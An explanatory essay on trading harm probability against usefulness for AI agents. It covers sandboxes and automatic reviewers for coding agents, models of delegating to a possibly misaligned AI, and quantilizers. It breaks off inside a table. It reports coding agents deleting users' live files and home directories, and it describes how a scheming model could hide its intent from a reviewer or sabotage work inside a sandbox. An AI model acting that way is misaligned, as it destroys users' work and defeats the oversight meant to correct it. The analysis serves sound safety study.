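# Trading off the probability of harm against usefulness when training and deploying AI agents

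## The choice between mechanisms, and what harm probability and usefulness mean

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money, often without anyone watching each step. Some of these actions can do damage. The agent may make a mistake, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it effectively pursues a different objective from that of the people it works for.

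The principal is the person or organisation that chooses how to train and deploy the agent. A company that trains a coding agent is a principal, and so, to a lesser extent, is a programmer who chooses the agent's permission setting. To make harm less likely, a principal can reward cautious behaviour in training, confine the agent to part of a computer, require a person's approval for certain actions, or add a guardrail, which is a check outside the agent that can block an action before the agent carries it out. The principal can also decide not to release the agent at all, as developers did with some agents in 2026. Each of these is a mechanism, and so is giving the agent full permission. Most mechanisms that lower the probability of harm also make the agent slower, costlier or more hesitant, so the principal has to decide how much usefulness to give up for a lower probability of harm.

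### A coding agent that may delete files

Coding agents can cause harm during routine work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its coding models, warns that instructions as ordinary as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a case that a programmer posted on Reddit in 2026. He had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 11 repair jobs to do on copies of his files and told it to leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. In the other, the agent was emptying a test folder that contained 614 links to the live files when it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The stored history he could have used to restore them was also lost. The case shows that this can happen but not how often, since hardly anyone posts about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

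Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has several mechanisms against this. By default it runs commands in a sandbox, where it can edit only the current project and has no network access, and it waits for the user's approval before doing anything outside the sandbox. Full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the need for approval. In April 2026 OpenAI added a setting between the two, in which a separate agent approves or denies each action that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions with this reviewer stop for a human about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. It also describes the setting as a compromise that is slower than full access. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks in which a simulated user made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model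 when it left those edits alone.

The choice of setting seems to matter. In July 2026, users reported that a later model, GPT-5.6, had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). He wrote that most of the cases came from full-access mode with neither sandbox nor automatic review. In these cases, he said, the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, in order to make a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he added that this happens "extremely rarely". Users can't work out from this how far the sandbox lowers the risk without knowing the number of accidents and the number of sessions in each mode.

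### Defining the two axes

Harm probability is the chance that the agent causes a specified harm over a stated unit, such as one action, one task or a whole deployment. The unit is easy to overlook, but it can affect whether a mechanism seems acceptable. Suppose one mechanism has a 2% chance of deleting something important on each task and another has a 0.5% chance. Over 200 tasks, if the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one such deletion is about 98% with the first mechanism and 63% with the second, so a principal may well reject both.

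The harm probability counts only the harm that the agent adds. Programmers delete their own files too, so files would be lost even without the agent, but not deploying it still has a harm probability of zero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which describes a theoretical design for an AI that only makes predictions, uses the same convention. It attributes to the system only the harm that releasing a prediction adds over withholding it, so it needs no assumption about how dangerous the world is otherwise. Under this convention, any harm the agent would have prevented must be counted as usefulness, or the comparison leaves it out.

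Usefulness is the value the principal gets from the agent. Studies usually measure something narrower, such as the share of tasks completed or a helpfulness score. Usefulness also depends on who the principal is, because the company that sells a coding agent and a customer whose directory the agent deletes don't have the same stake in a quick, uninterrupted session.

Once harm probability and usefulness are defined, a mechanism is dominated if another available mechanism is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A principal who cares only about these two measures has no reason to pick a dominated mechanism. The frontier is the set of available mechanisms that are not dominated.

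### Weighing harm and capping it

This example uses invented numbers. Mechanism A gives the newest coding model full access. Mechanism B puts the same model in a sandbox with an automatic reviewer. Mechanism C puts an older, weaker model in that sandbox, where it gets less done and makes more mistakes. The harm is the loss of important files on a given task, and L is how bad that loss is, measured in the same units as usefulness. The last three columns give usefulness minus harm probability times L.

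| Mechanism | Usefulness | Harm probability | Net value, L = 500 | Net value, L = 5,000 | Net value, L = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new model, full access | 100 | 2% | 90 | 0 | −300 |
| B: new model, sandbox and reviewer | 90 | 0.5% | 87.5 | 65 | −10 |
| C: old model, sandbox and reviewer | 85 | 0.8% | 81 | 45 | −75 |
| Not deploying | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is dominated because B is more useful and less likely to do harm, so C is not the best choice at any value of L. The other three options are on the frontier, and the choice among them depends on L. Going from A to B gives up 10 units of usefulness and lowers the probability of harm by 1.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile once 0.015 × L exceeds 10, or when L is above about 667. B stays the best choice until L reaches 18,000, where 0.005 × L equals 90. Above that, the principal should not deploy. A programmer with a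 fresh backup elsewhere might put L at a few hundred and sensibly choose full access, but should not choose it without the backup.

This way of choosing is weighing, in which the principal decides how much harm counts against usefulness and picks the option with the highest score. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) does this on a small scale in a tool for command-line agents. The tool steers the model away from harmful commands by changing its internal activations, but steering too hard makes the model repeat itself or break off mid-sentence. A second language model therefore tries several strengths and ranks the resulting actions by a score that gives safety a weight of 0.6 and utility 0.4. This makes one point of safety worth 1.5 points of utility, whatever the command is.

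The alternative is capping, where the principal sets a maximum harm probability and gets as much usefulness as it can within that limit. Under a cap of 1% per task, A alone is not allowed. B alone is allowed, but it leaves half of the allowance unused. If the principal can switch between mechanisms, it does better to use A for a randomly chosen third of the tasks and B for the rest. The average harm probability is then exactly 1% (a third of 2% plus two thirds of 0.5%), and usefulness rises from 90 to 93.3.

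A cap on the probability of harm implies a value for L, even if the principal never chooses one. At a cap of 1%, allowing one more percentage point of harm probability would add 6.67 units of usefulness, so the principal is acting as if L were 667. At a cap of 0.3%, the best it can do is use B for 60% of tasks and leave the rest undone, which gives a usefulness of 54 and raises the implied L to 18,000. Capping and weighing also respond differently when agents improve. If every mechanism became ten times as useful, a principal that weighs harm against usefulness would keep choosing full access until L reached about 6,667, while one with a 1% cap would keep its harm probability where it was.

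*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of capping in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The system is a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The argument has to show that the probability of unacceptable harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000. It allows 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and the same for scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from the people in charge and works toward them covertly. Usefulness might suffer less if the larger share went to whichever harm is harder to prevent without losing usefulness. A cap this tight can also come close to a ban. If it applied per task to the file-deleting agent, the principal could use B on one task in a hundred and would have to leave the rest undone.

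Choosing between mechanisms according to the task can do better than mixing them at random. Suppose that all the risk comes from the tenth of tasks that involve deleting something, that the principal can recognise those tasks, and that B lowers usefulness by the same 10 units on every task. Using B on those tasks and A on the rest gives B's harm probability of 0.5% with a usefulness of 99. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same argument for expensive precautions in general. A precaution that multiplies the cost of an action by 100 raises the total cost by only about 10% if it is applied to 0.1% of actions. Both calculations assume that the dangerous actions can be identified beforehand, which is not always the case. The agent that emptied the programmer's test folder, for example, mistook a dangerous deletion for a routine one.

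### Other definitions of the axes

So far harm has meant lost files, and usefulness has meant value to whoever runs the agent. The definitions are less obvious when the stakes are larger. Buck Shlegeris, who works on risks from advanced AI, lists three pairs of definitions in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. He has in mind a reasonable but rushed developer, for instance one with a competitor that is a year behind and would be dangerous if it caught up.

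One pair of definitions compares the risk from acting with the risk from not acting. Safety is the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people cause none. Both now measure the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so the developer no longer chooses L. If the percentages in the table are chances of catastrophe, and others have a 10% chance of causing one that an agent of usefulness 100 would cut to 5%, the two risks add up to roughly 7% for A, 6% for B and 10% for not deploying. Not deploying, the safest option in the table, is now the worst. It would have the lowest total risk only if an agent of usefulness 100 cut the outside risk by less than about 0.56 percentage points, and A would have the lowest only if the cut were more than 15 points. People are most likely to disagree about this pair of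 definitions, because hardly anyone can measure how much risk an AI removes by being deployed, and a developer that wants to deploy has an incentive to guess high.

Another option is to define usefulness as the developer's rate of progress toward its goals, relative to the rate it would have if it ignored the risk from its own AI. Shlegeris gives the example of a precaution that is as bad for the developer as a 20% slowdown of everything it does. How much a slowdown matters then depends on when the work has to be finished. Suppose a project would take ten months with A and 11.1 months with B, and what matters is finishing before a competitor. If the competitor will finish in 12 months, both A and B are fast enough, so A's extra speed has no value. If the competitor will finish in 11 months, only A is fast enough, and choosing B loses the whole value of the project even though B is only 10%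 slower.

In the remaining pair of definitions, safety is the expected value if the model is scheming, and usefulness is the expected value if it is not. Shlegeris simplifies safety further, to the probability of catastrophe given that the model is scheming. Research on overseeing models that may be scheming uses the same two axes. Ordinary mistakes now count against usefulness, because a model that isn't scheming makes them too. With L set at 2,000 for lost files, the usefulness of A, B and C is 60, 80 and 69. A scheming model might, for example, have a 40% chance of carrying out disastrous sabotage under A, 30% under B and 10% under C, where the old model is too weak to do much. C, which was dominated earlier, would then be on the frontier, and B would dominate A. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn against treating their own reviewer as protection against scheming, because a model that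 hides its intent can write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

Shlegeris thinks the choice of pair doesn't much matter for his purposes, since a reasonable developer will have some utility function over either. This is right, provided the function also accounts for whatever the axes leave out. C looked pointless in the table because the table had no column for sabotage, and a principal who discarded C at that stage would not have it later.

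### Better techniques and larger budgets

Shlegeris uses the model mainly to separate two ways of reducing risk. Better safety techniques move the frontier outward, so that the same sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety. A larger safety budget, meaning a greater willingness to give up usefulness for a lower harm probability, moves the principal to a different point on the same frontier. Suppose the principal must choose one mechanism and will give up at most 5 of the 100 units of usefulness that A offers. It stays with A, which has a 2% probability of harm. Engineers could lower this to 0.5% by making the reviewer in B less obstructive, so that B's usefulness rose from 90 to 96 and the principal switched to it. Persuading the principal to give up 10 units instead of 5 would have the same effect on risk. At the high end, a larger budget means not training or not deploying a model whose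 risks the developer can't control.

Cheap techniques appeal to anyone who doubts that budgets will grow. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI behaviour to a model's training data, argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low "safety tax", meaning little lost capability and little difficulty of implementation. That is plausible, but adoption alone does not determine how much harm follows. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) offers a tool for exploring whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems when developers compete. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that every company knows about but that leaves deployed systems just as risky as before.

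The table shows that this can happen with a single principal and no competitor. At an L of 700, the principal chooses B, whose net value is 86.5, over A, whose net value is 86. If a new technique lowers A's harm probability from 2% to 1.8%, A's net value rises to 87.4 and the principal switches to A, which raises the actual probability of harm from 0.5% to 1.8%. Under a 1% cap with mixing, the same technique raises usefulness from 93.3 to about 93.8 and leaves the harm probability at 1%. In both cases the principal gains by its own valuation. Anyone who gives the harm more weight, such as a bystander who bears it, may have lost.

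The distinction depends on the assumption that principals trade efficiently, taking whichever precautions reduce the most risk per unit of cost. Shlegeris expects this of a rushed but reasonable developer, and of one that makes concessions, up to some fixed cost, to employees who understand the risks and choose what to ask for. He doesn't expect it of a company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because such a company will adopt the measures that satisfy those people. It may then choose a worse technique because it is easier to explain and verify. He argues that a law capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover would restore efficient choices, but he thinks such a law is implausible and expects that official risk assessments would be inaccurate anyway.

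Even an efficient principal needs to know where its mechanisms lie on the two axes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to try to expand the frontier, typically by improving the performance of a safe design. Sometimes a design improves both axes at once. For example, models that reason step by step in readable text perform better and are easier to oversee. Often, though, cost or complexity forces a developer to pick one design, which rules out the kind of mixing that gained 3.3 units above. To make that choice, the paper recommends measuring the tradeoff in a setting as close to the real deployment as possible. It adds that "performance" must mean something specific, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability, and that the right choice differs from case to case.

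Published claims about the frontier meet this standard to different degrees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over the company's earlier models because it handles harmful requests more safely and is also more helpful on legitimate ones. If so, the earlier models are dominated on those two measures. But the company built its tests of harmful requests around cases that existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such tests can rank models, though they may be tilted against the older ones whose failures were used to write them, but they can't supply the 2% or the 0.5% that a principal would need. The company also ran a simulation closer to real use, on more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour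 as its predecessor. Flags are evidence only about harm, so placing Astra on a frontier would also require a measure of how much useful work it did on those tasks.

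## An economic model of delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

The table of coding-agent settings gave every mechanism a known harm probability, such as 2% per task. A principal who can't tell whether an AI is misaligned doesn't know this probability. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how much such a principal should still delegate to the AI. They compare mechanisms by two payoffs, one if the AI is aligned and one if it is misaligned.

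The running example is a hospital deciding which patients should get a risky treatment. A treatment that works is worth 1 to the hospital, a treatment that fails is worth -1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0, so treating a patient is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1/2. The hospital sorts patients into groups, for instance by age, and knows from past data how often the treatment works in each group (the group's base rate). An AI that reads scans, genetic markers and clinical notes might be able to predict which patients within a group will benefit, but the hospital can't check its reasoning. The same payoffs could describe other risky actions with a safe alternative, such as letting a coding agent delete a file, where the safe alternative is to refuse.

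The hospital has two controls. It can fix a treatment rate (the share of each group that gets the treatment) and let the AI pick the patients. It can also limit the AI's inputs. Fudenberg and Liang express this limit as a lower and an upper bound on the chance of success that the inputs can reveal for any patient. With bounds of 0 and 1, the inputs may reveal exactly who will benefit and who won't. With both bounds at the base rate, they reveal nothing the hospital didn't already know. With bounds of 1/3 and 1, they may reveal that some patients are certain to benefit, but never that a patient's chance is below 1/3.

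An aligned AI picks patients to maximise the hospital's payoff, and a misaligned AI picks them to minimise it. The hospital also doesn't know how the inputs relate to success, beyond what the bounds imply. The best-case payoff combines an aligned AI with the most helpful relationship that the bounds allow, and the worst-case payoff combines a misaligned AI with the most harmful one. The frontier consists of the pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs in which neither can be raised without lowering the other. Shlegeris uses a similar pair of axes, one for when the model is scheming and one for when it isn't.

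The hospital picks a point on the frontier by maximising a weighted average of the worst case and the best case, a criterion the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. It ignores the best case if the weight on the worst case is 1, and behaves as if the AI were certainly aligned if that weight is 0.

### Unrestricted inputs

Suppose the treatment works for 4/9 of the patients in a group. If the hospital ignores the AI, it treats nobody, because a patient is more likely to lose than gain from treatment. Its payoff is then 0 whether or not the AI is aligned. Fudenberg and Liang call this the distrust point. If the treatment worked for 7/10 of the group, a hospital that ignored the AI would treat everybody and get 0.4, again whether or not the AI is aligned.

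At the reliance point, the hospital gives the AI as much room to improve the choice of patients as the inputs allow. With unrestricted inputs, the hospital does this by setting the treatment rate to the base rate of 4/9. An aligned AI then selects exactly the patients who will benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI selects the same number from the 5/9 of patients who won't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. At a treatment rate of 2/9, the payoffs would be 2/9 and −2/9. The frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, so raising the best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount.

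The slope is the same in groups where treatment usually works. With a base rate of 7/10, an aligned AI leaves out the 3/10 who won't benefit, which raises the payoff from 0.4 to 0.7. A misaligned AI leaves out 3/10 who would have benefited, which lowers it to 0.1. Any discretion that lets an aligned AI raise the payoff lets a misaligned one lower it by the same amount. A hospital that puts more than half its weight on the worst case should therefore ignore the AI, and one that puts less than half should rely on it fully.

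Changing the treatment rate only moves the hospital along this line, but having a fixed rate at all protects it against a misaligned AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) used an earlier version of the model without a fixed rate. The AI reported how its inputs related to success, and the hospital treated everyone whose reported chance of success was at least 1/2. Suppose a treatment works for 40% of patients, and an input perfectly separates them from the other 60%. A misaligned AI can report that the treatment works for two thirds of the patients it can't help and for none of the patients it can. The report fits the known average of 40%, so the hospital can't detect the lie, and it treats 60% of its patients without helping any of them. With the rate fixed at 40%, the loss would be 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the best-case payoff would still be 0.4.

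### One-sided limits on inputs

Limits on the AI's inputs can change the slope. Suppose the group again has a base rate of 4/9 and the hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI's inputs are unrestricted and the treatment rate is 4/9, the hospital's weighted payoff is 5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9, or −1/9, so it would do better to ignore the AI.

Suppose the hospital sets the bounds at 1/3 and 1 and lowers the treatment rate to 1/6. In the best case, the inputs show that a sixth of the patients are certain to benefit and that each of the rest has a 1/3 chance. An aligned AI picks that sixth, for a payoff of 1/6. A misaligned AI picks the same number from the rest, but the treatment works for a third of them, so the payoff is only −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss, and the weighted payoff is 1/36.

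Fudenberg and Liang prove that this is the best the hospital can do at a weight of 5/8. The table below applies their formulas to other lower bounds, with the upper bound kept at 1 and the treatment rate set to the largest share of patients who could be certain to benefit.

| Lower bound | Treatment rate | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrestricted) | 0.444 | 0.444 | −0.444 | −0.111 |
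| 1/5 | 0.306 | 0.306 | −0.183 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.056 | 0.028 |
| 2/5 | 0.074 | 0.074 | −0.015 | 0.019 |
| 4/9 (no information) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the lower bound reduces the loss from each wrongly chosen patient, but it also leaves fewer patients whom the hospital can identify from the inputs as certain to benefit. Once the bound exceeds 1/3, the hospital loses more from having fewer good candidates than it gains from making wrong choices less harmful.

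Lowering the upper bound has no such advantage. If the bounds were 0 and 8/9, the hospital would have to treat half the group to use all the information the inputs could provide. The best case would fall to 7/18, because a ninth of the chosen patients would not benefit, and the worst case would fall to −1/2. The weighted payoff would be −1/6, which is worse than with no limits. Strong evidence that a treatment will work is useful to an aligned AI but of little use to a misaligned one, which needs strong evidence that the treatment will fail to find patients to harm. In groups where the hospital would treat everyone by default, the AI has to find the patients to leave out, so the hospital should allow strong evidence of failure and limit strong evidence of success.

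A coding agent that has to free up disk space is a rough parallel. Its principal could give it a list of temporary files that are definitely safe to delete, and withhold anything that shows which other files are irreplaceable. An agent that wanted to do damage would then have to guess which files to delete.

### Which groups to leave to the AI

Fudenberg and Liang's larger example has three groups of patients: those aged 18–39, with a base rate of 4/9; those aged 40–75, with a base rate of 7/10; and those over 75, with a base rate of 1/10. As the hospital puts more weight on the worst case, it stops relying on the AI first for patients over 75, then for those aged 40–75, and last for those aged 18–39. The farther a group's base rate is from 1/2, the sooner the hospital stops relying on the AI for that group.

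Among the over-75s, for example, the hospital treats nobody by default and gains 1 from each well-chosen patient. It can limit the loss from a badly chosen patient by raising the lower bound on the chances, but not above 1/10, because the chances have to average 1/10. The expected loss from each badly chosen patient is therefore at least 0.8 (a 9/10 chance of losing 1 minus a 1/10 chance of gaining 1). The gain per patient is at most 1.25 times the loss, so the AI is worth using only if the weight on the worst case is below 5/9. In the youngest group, the lower bound can rise almost to 4/9, where the loss from a badly chosen patient is only 1/9, so the hospital can use the AI at any weight below 9/10. For those aged 40–75, the AI chooses whom to leave untreated, and the loss from a wrong choice is at least 0.4, so the AI is worth using only if the weight is below 5/7.

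The next table gives these limits and those for a hospital with fewer controls. In the column without controls, there is no fixed rate, so the AI also decides how many patients get the treatment.

| Group | Base rate | Highest weight on the worst case, no controls | With a fixed rate | With a fixed rate and input limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
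| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The fixed rate matters most for the over-75s, because without it a misaligned AI could treat the nine tenths of them who won't benefit. The input limits matter most for the youngest group.

The hospital can also use the AI but let it decide very little. At a weight of 5/8, the hospital uses the AI for patients aged 40–75 only to choose the 6.5% who go untreated, which raises its weighted payoff from 0.4 to about 0.404. In the youngest group, the gain of 1/36 is a sixteenth of what the hospital would get from an AI it knew was aligned.

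The ordering by distance from 1/2 holds only if a failed treatment does as much harm as a successful one does good. If failure did twice as much harm as success did good, treatment would be worthwhile only above a 2/3 chance of success. Under the general version of the rule, the hospital would then rely on the AI longest for patients aged 40–75, whose base rate is just above 2/3. Fudenberg and Liang leave out groups whose base rate lies between 1/2 and such a higher threshold, but many of the risky actions of AI agents probably fall in that range. For example, if an action does 100 times as much harm when it goes badly as it does good when it goes well, it is worthwhile only above about a 99% chance of success, so a 98% chance is too low.

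### Managers with known biases

In economic research that began with Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) and was later applied to AI, a principal relies on a manager who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal doesn't tie payments to the result and can only restrict which decisions the manager may make. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the manager knows the right figure but always wants to spend 10 more. If the loss to the principal grows with the square of the error, the principal does best to let the manager choose any budget up to 90, accepting some overspending to make use of the manager's knowledge.

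A cap works here because the principal knows that the manager will err upward. A principal who doesn't know a misaligned AI's goals can't tell which decisions to rule out, and this is a reason to plan for the worst case instead.

Fudenberg and Liang's fixed treatment rate closely resembles a hiring rule in Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021), which studies a firm that has each applicant's test result and a manager who also interviews them. The firm can set the share of applicants to accept at each test result and let the manager choose which ones. In a working version of the paper, Frankel (2019) assumes that the manager cares about an applicant's quality plus a personal bias, such as a liking for people who seem friendly. In his main example, where qualities, signals and biases are all normally distributed, a more biased or less informed manager should face acceptance rates that rise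 more steeply with the test result, which reduces the influence of the manager's judgement without eliminating it. The firm could get the same result by requiring a certain average test score among the people hired and leaving the rest to the manager.

Fudenberg and Liang add a limit on what the decision-maker can know, which they say earlier work on delegation had not considered. But they drop the intermediate degrees of bias, so their AI is either perfectly aligned or a perfect adversary, although their own definition of misalignment is broader. They suggest that later work could give the AI a mixture of the principal's aims and its own. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (Fish, Sen and Ziani, 2025) studies partial alignment in settings such as graduate admissions, where a professor can either review applicants personally or leave the review to a committee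 that evaluates them efficiently but by a somewhat different standard.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a misaligned AI is an adversary. Suppose instead that it pursued a goal unrelated to patients' health, so that its choices were no better or worse than random. In the group with the base rate of 4/9, with the same weight of 5/8 on the bad case, unrestricted inputs would give a weighted payoff of about 0.136. The bounds of 1/3 and 1, with the treatment rate of 1/6, would lower it to about 0.051. Planning for an adversary protects against every other kind of misalignment, since no other goal can lead to a worse result, but a hospital whose AI is merely indifferent would lose much of the payoff by doing so.

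### Repeated decisions, quotas and certified inputs

The hospital in the model decides once, whereas a principal who uses an AI agent for months can learn from many outcomes. Fudenberg and Liang note that early delegation would then have the extra benefit of producing information about alignment, and the extra risk that harm may come before the principal has learned enough. A misaligned AI might also behave well while it expects the principal to be watching. The 2025 version of *Friend or Foe* contrasts its approach with a model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in which the principal tests an AI that can't tell tests from real tasks. If the AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, the principal does as well as if misalignment were not a problem, because misaligned AIs either slip at some point or behave well to avoid detection.

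A principal can only fix the rate of something it can count. Hospitals can count treated patients, and Fudenberg and Liang point out that American regulators already use selection and approval rates to decide which employers and lenders to examine further. It is less clear what a principal should count in a coding agent's work. A quota on delete commands does little if a single command can remove tens of thousands of files. The right number of deletions also varies from folder to folder, while the economic model requires a stable base rate. Because the treatment rate is an exact quota, even an aligned AI has to fill it when there are no good candidates.

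The limits on inputs are even harder to put into practice. A test that came back positive for three in eight of the patients who would benefit, and for nobody else, would satisfy the bounds of 1/3 and 1 in the youngest group. But a hospital that knew it had such a test could treat the patients who tested positive without needing the AI. The AI is useful only if the hospital knows how much the inputs can reveal but not what they indicate. Adding random noise to the records can guarantee that they don't reveal too much, but it usually weakens the evidence in both directions, while the best limits weaken it in only one. Fudenberg and Liang let the principal choose the bounds freely and leave deriving them from the statistical properties of actual data to later work.

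### When the weight is a probability

The 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* treats the weight of 5/8 as a measure of how much the hospital cares about the worst case, not as a 62.5% chance that the AI is misaligned. A hospital could think misalignment unlikely and still choose a high weight.

Even a hospital that wanted to use the probability of misalignment would have difficulty, because the worst case combines a misaligned AI with unhelpful inputs and the best case combines an aligned AI with helpful ones. Suppose the inputs for the youngest group reveal nothing. If the AI has to treat a sixth of the group, it chooses at random whether or not it is aligned. The payoff is −1/54 either way, so the probability of misalignment makes no difference. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that future work separate uncertainty about the AI's alignment from uncertainty about the inputs.

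In *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), the AI only gives advice, and a person who may have information of her own makes the decision. The AI reports its belief truthfully with a known probability, and otherwise may report anything. The decision-maker chooses the rule that gives her the highest expected payoff, assuming the AI is as harmful as possible whenever it isn't truthful. This is Hurwicz's criterion again, but the weight on the worst case is an actual probability, the probability that the AI is misaligned. Unlike the hospital in *Friend or Foe*, the decision-maker knows how informative the AI's evidence is and is unsure only whether the AI will report it honestly.

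Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule is to take the AI's report at face value if it falls within a certain range, which they call the trust region, and otherwise to replace it with a value at the edge of that range. Their example is a doctor who has to decide whether a patient needs further tests. She and the AI each have independent evidence about whether the patient is sick, and missing a sick patient is as bad as testing a healthy one. Their formula gives these ranges:

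| Probability that the AI is truthful | Reported chances of illness that the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None, so she ignores the AI |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being truthful and reports a 99% chance that the patient is sick, while the doctor's own evidence implies 20%. If she takes the report at face value, the combined probability is about 96%, and she would order the tests. If she discounts the report to 76%, the combined probability falls to about 44%, and she wouldn't. She should discount extreme reports because a truthful AI seldom has such strong evidence, while a misaligned one would often make extreme claims if she acted on them.

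This seems to conflict with *Friend or Foe*, where the hospital should let the AI's inputs be as conclusive as possible in one direction. The difference probably comes from the treatment rate. A misaligned AI that must fill a quota of one sixth can't do more damage by claiming to be certain about everyone. But nothing in the doctor's case limits how often the AI can claim to be certain, so she has to limit how much such a claim influences her.

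Using a probability makes the rule easier to interpret, but the doctor then needs to know that probability, which Dworczak and Smolin take as given. Whether she accepts a report of 85% as it stands depends on whether the probability is 90% or 99%. To tell the two apart, she would need good evidence about a kind of failure that is rare in both cases.

The results also depend on how many options the decision-maker has. When a question has many possible answers, an AI that is usually misaligned can still be useful. Suppose there are ten equally likely diagnoses, and the AI knows the right one but reports it truthfully only 20% of the time. A misaligned AI has to spread its lies over the other nine, so the diagnosis it names still has a 20% chance of being right, up from 10% without its report. In such problems, the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of possible answers.

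A person who has only two options and no information of her own can't use such weak advice. She should either follow the AI completely or ignore it, and Dworczak and Smolin show that she should follow it only if it is truthful more than half the time. The threshold is higher when one option is much better than the other on average. If the hospital in *Friend or Foe* had to follow or ignore an all-knowing AI's advice on each patient over 75, without a fixed rate, it should follow the advice only if the AI was truthful with a probability above 90%. A user who has to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands but can't judge them is in much the same position.

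## Rules that cap the probability of harm from an agent's actions

Small risks add up over the actions in a session, as they do over many tasks. If a coding agent runs 1,000 commands and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A principal who wants to cap the probability of harm has to decide whether the cap applies to each action or to the whole deployment.

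Limiting each of 1,000 equally risky commands to a 0.001% chance of harm keeps the chance of any harm during the session at or below 1%, even if the chances aren't independent, because the probability of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. At 0.1% per command, the session's risk depends much more on how the harms are related. It is still 0.1% if a single misunderstanding would make either all of the commands harmful or none of them, but 100% if no two harms can occur in the same session.

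A cap on the whole deployment also lets the principal accept more risk from some actions than from others. Suppose a job consists of 999 nearly riskless commands and one database update with a 0.5% chance of harm. A 1% cap on the deployment allows the update, while a cap of 0.001% per action blocks it, and the job may fail. Raising the cap per action to 0.5% would allow the update, but it would also allow 1,000 such updates, with a 99% chance of at least one harm. The drawback of a deployment cap is that someone has to keep a running total of the risk. Some training methods similarly limit an agent's average cost over a whole episode.

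### Quantilizers

Most ways of capping harm require an estimate of how dangerous each action is, but a quantilizer doesn't. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. She was concerned with agents whose goals leave out something important. For example, an agent that tries only to make money on the stock market might crash the market.

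The principal starts with a trusted distribution, such as the probabilities that a careful programmer would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they score on the task and keeps the best ones, up to a share q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability. At q = 1 it imitates the programmer, and as q approaches zero it takes the highest-scoring action that the programmer might take.

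Write γ(a) for the trusted probability of action a and c(a) for its cost, which can't be negative. The quantilizer takes each action it has kept with probability γ(a)/q and never takes the others, so:

expected cost = sum over kept actions of γ(a) × c(a) / q ≤ (sum over all actions of γ(a) × c(a)) / q

The inequality holds because adding the costs of the other actions can only raise the sum. The right-hand side is the expected cost of the trusted distribution divided by q, so the expected cost of drawing from the top tenth is at most ten times that of imitation. If c(a) is the probability that action a causes harm, the bound caps the probability of harm.

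Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and careful programmers in that situation behave as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Trusted probability | Space freed | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 90% | 2 GB | 0.02% |
| Delete old build files | 9% | 10 GB | 0.4% |
| Delete old datasets | 0.9% | 50 GB | 4% |
| Delete unfamiliar folders | 0.1% | 200 GB | 10% |

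The programmers' overall harm probability is 0.1%. A quantilizer that ranks actions by the space they free gives these results:

| q | Average space freed | Actual harm probability | Guaranteed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
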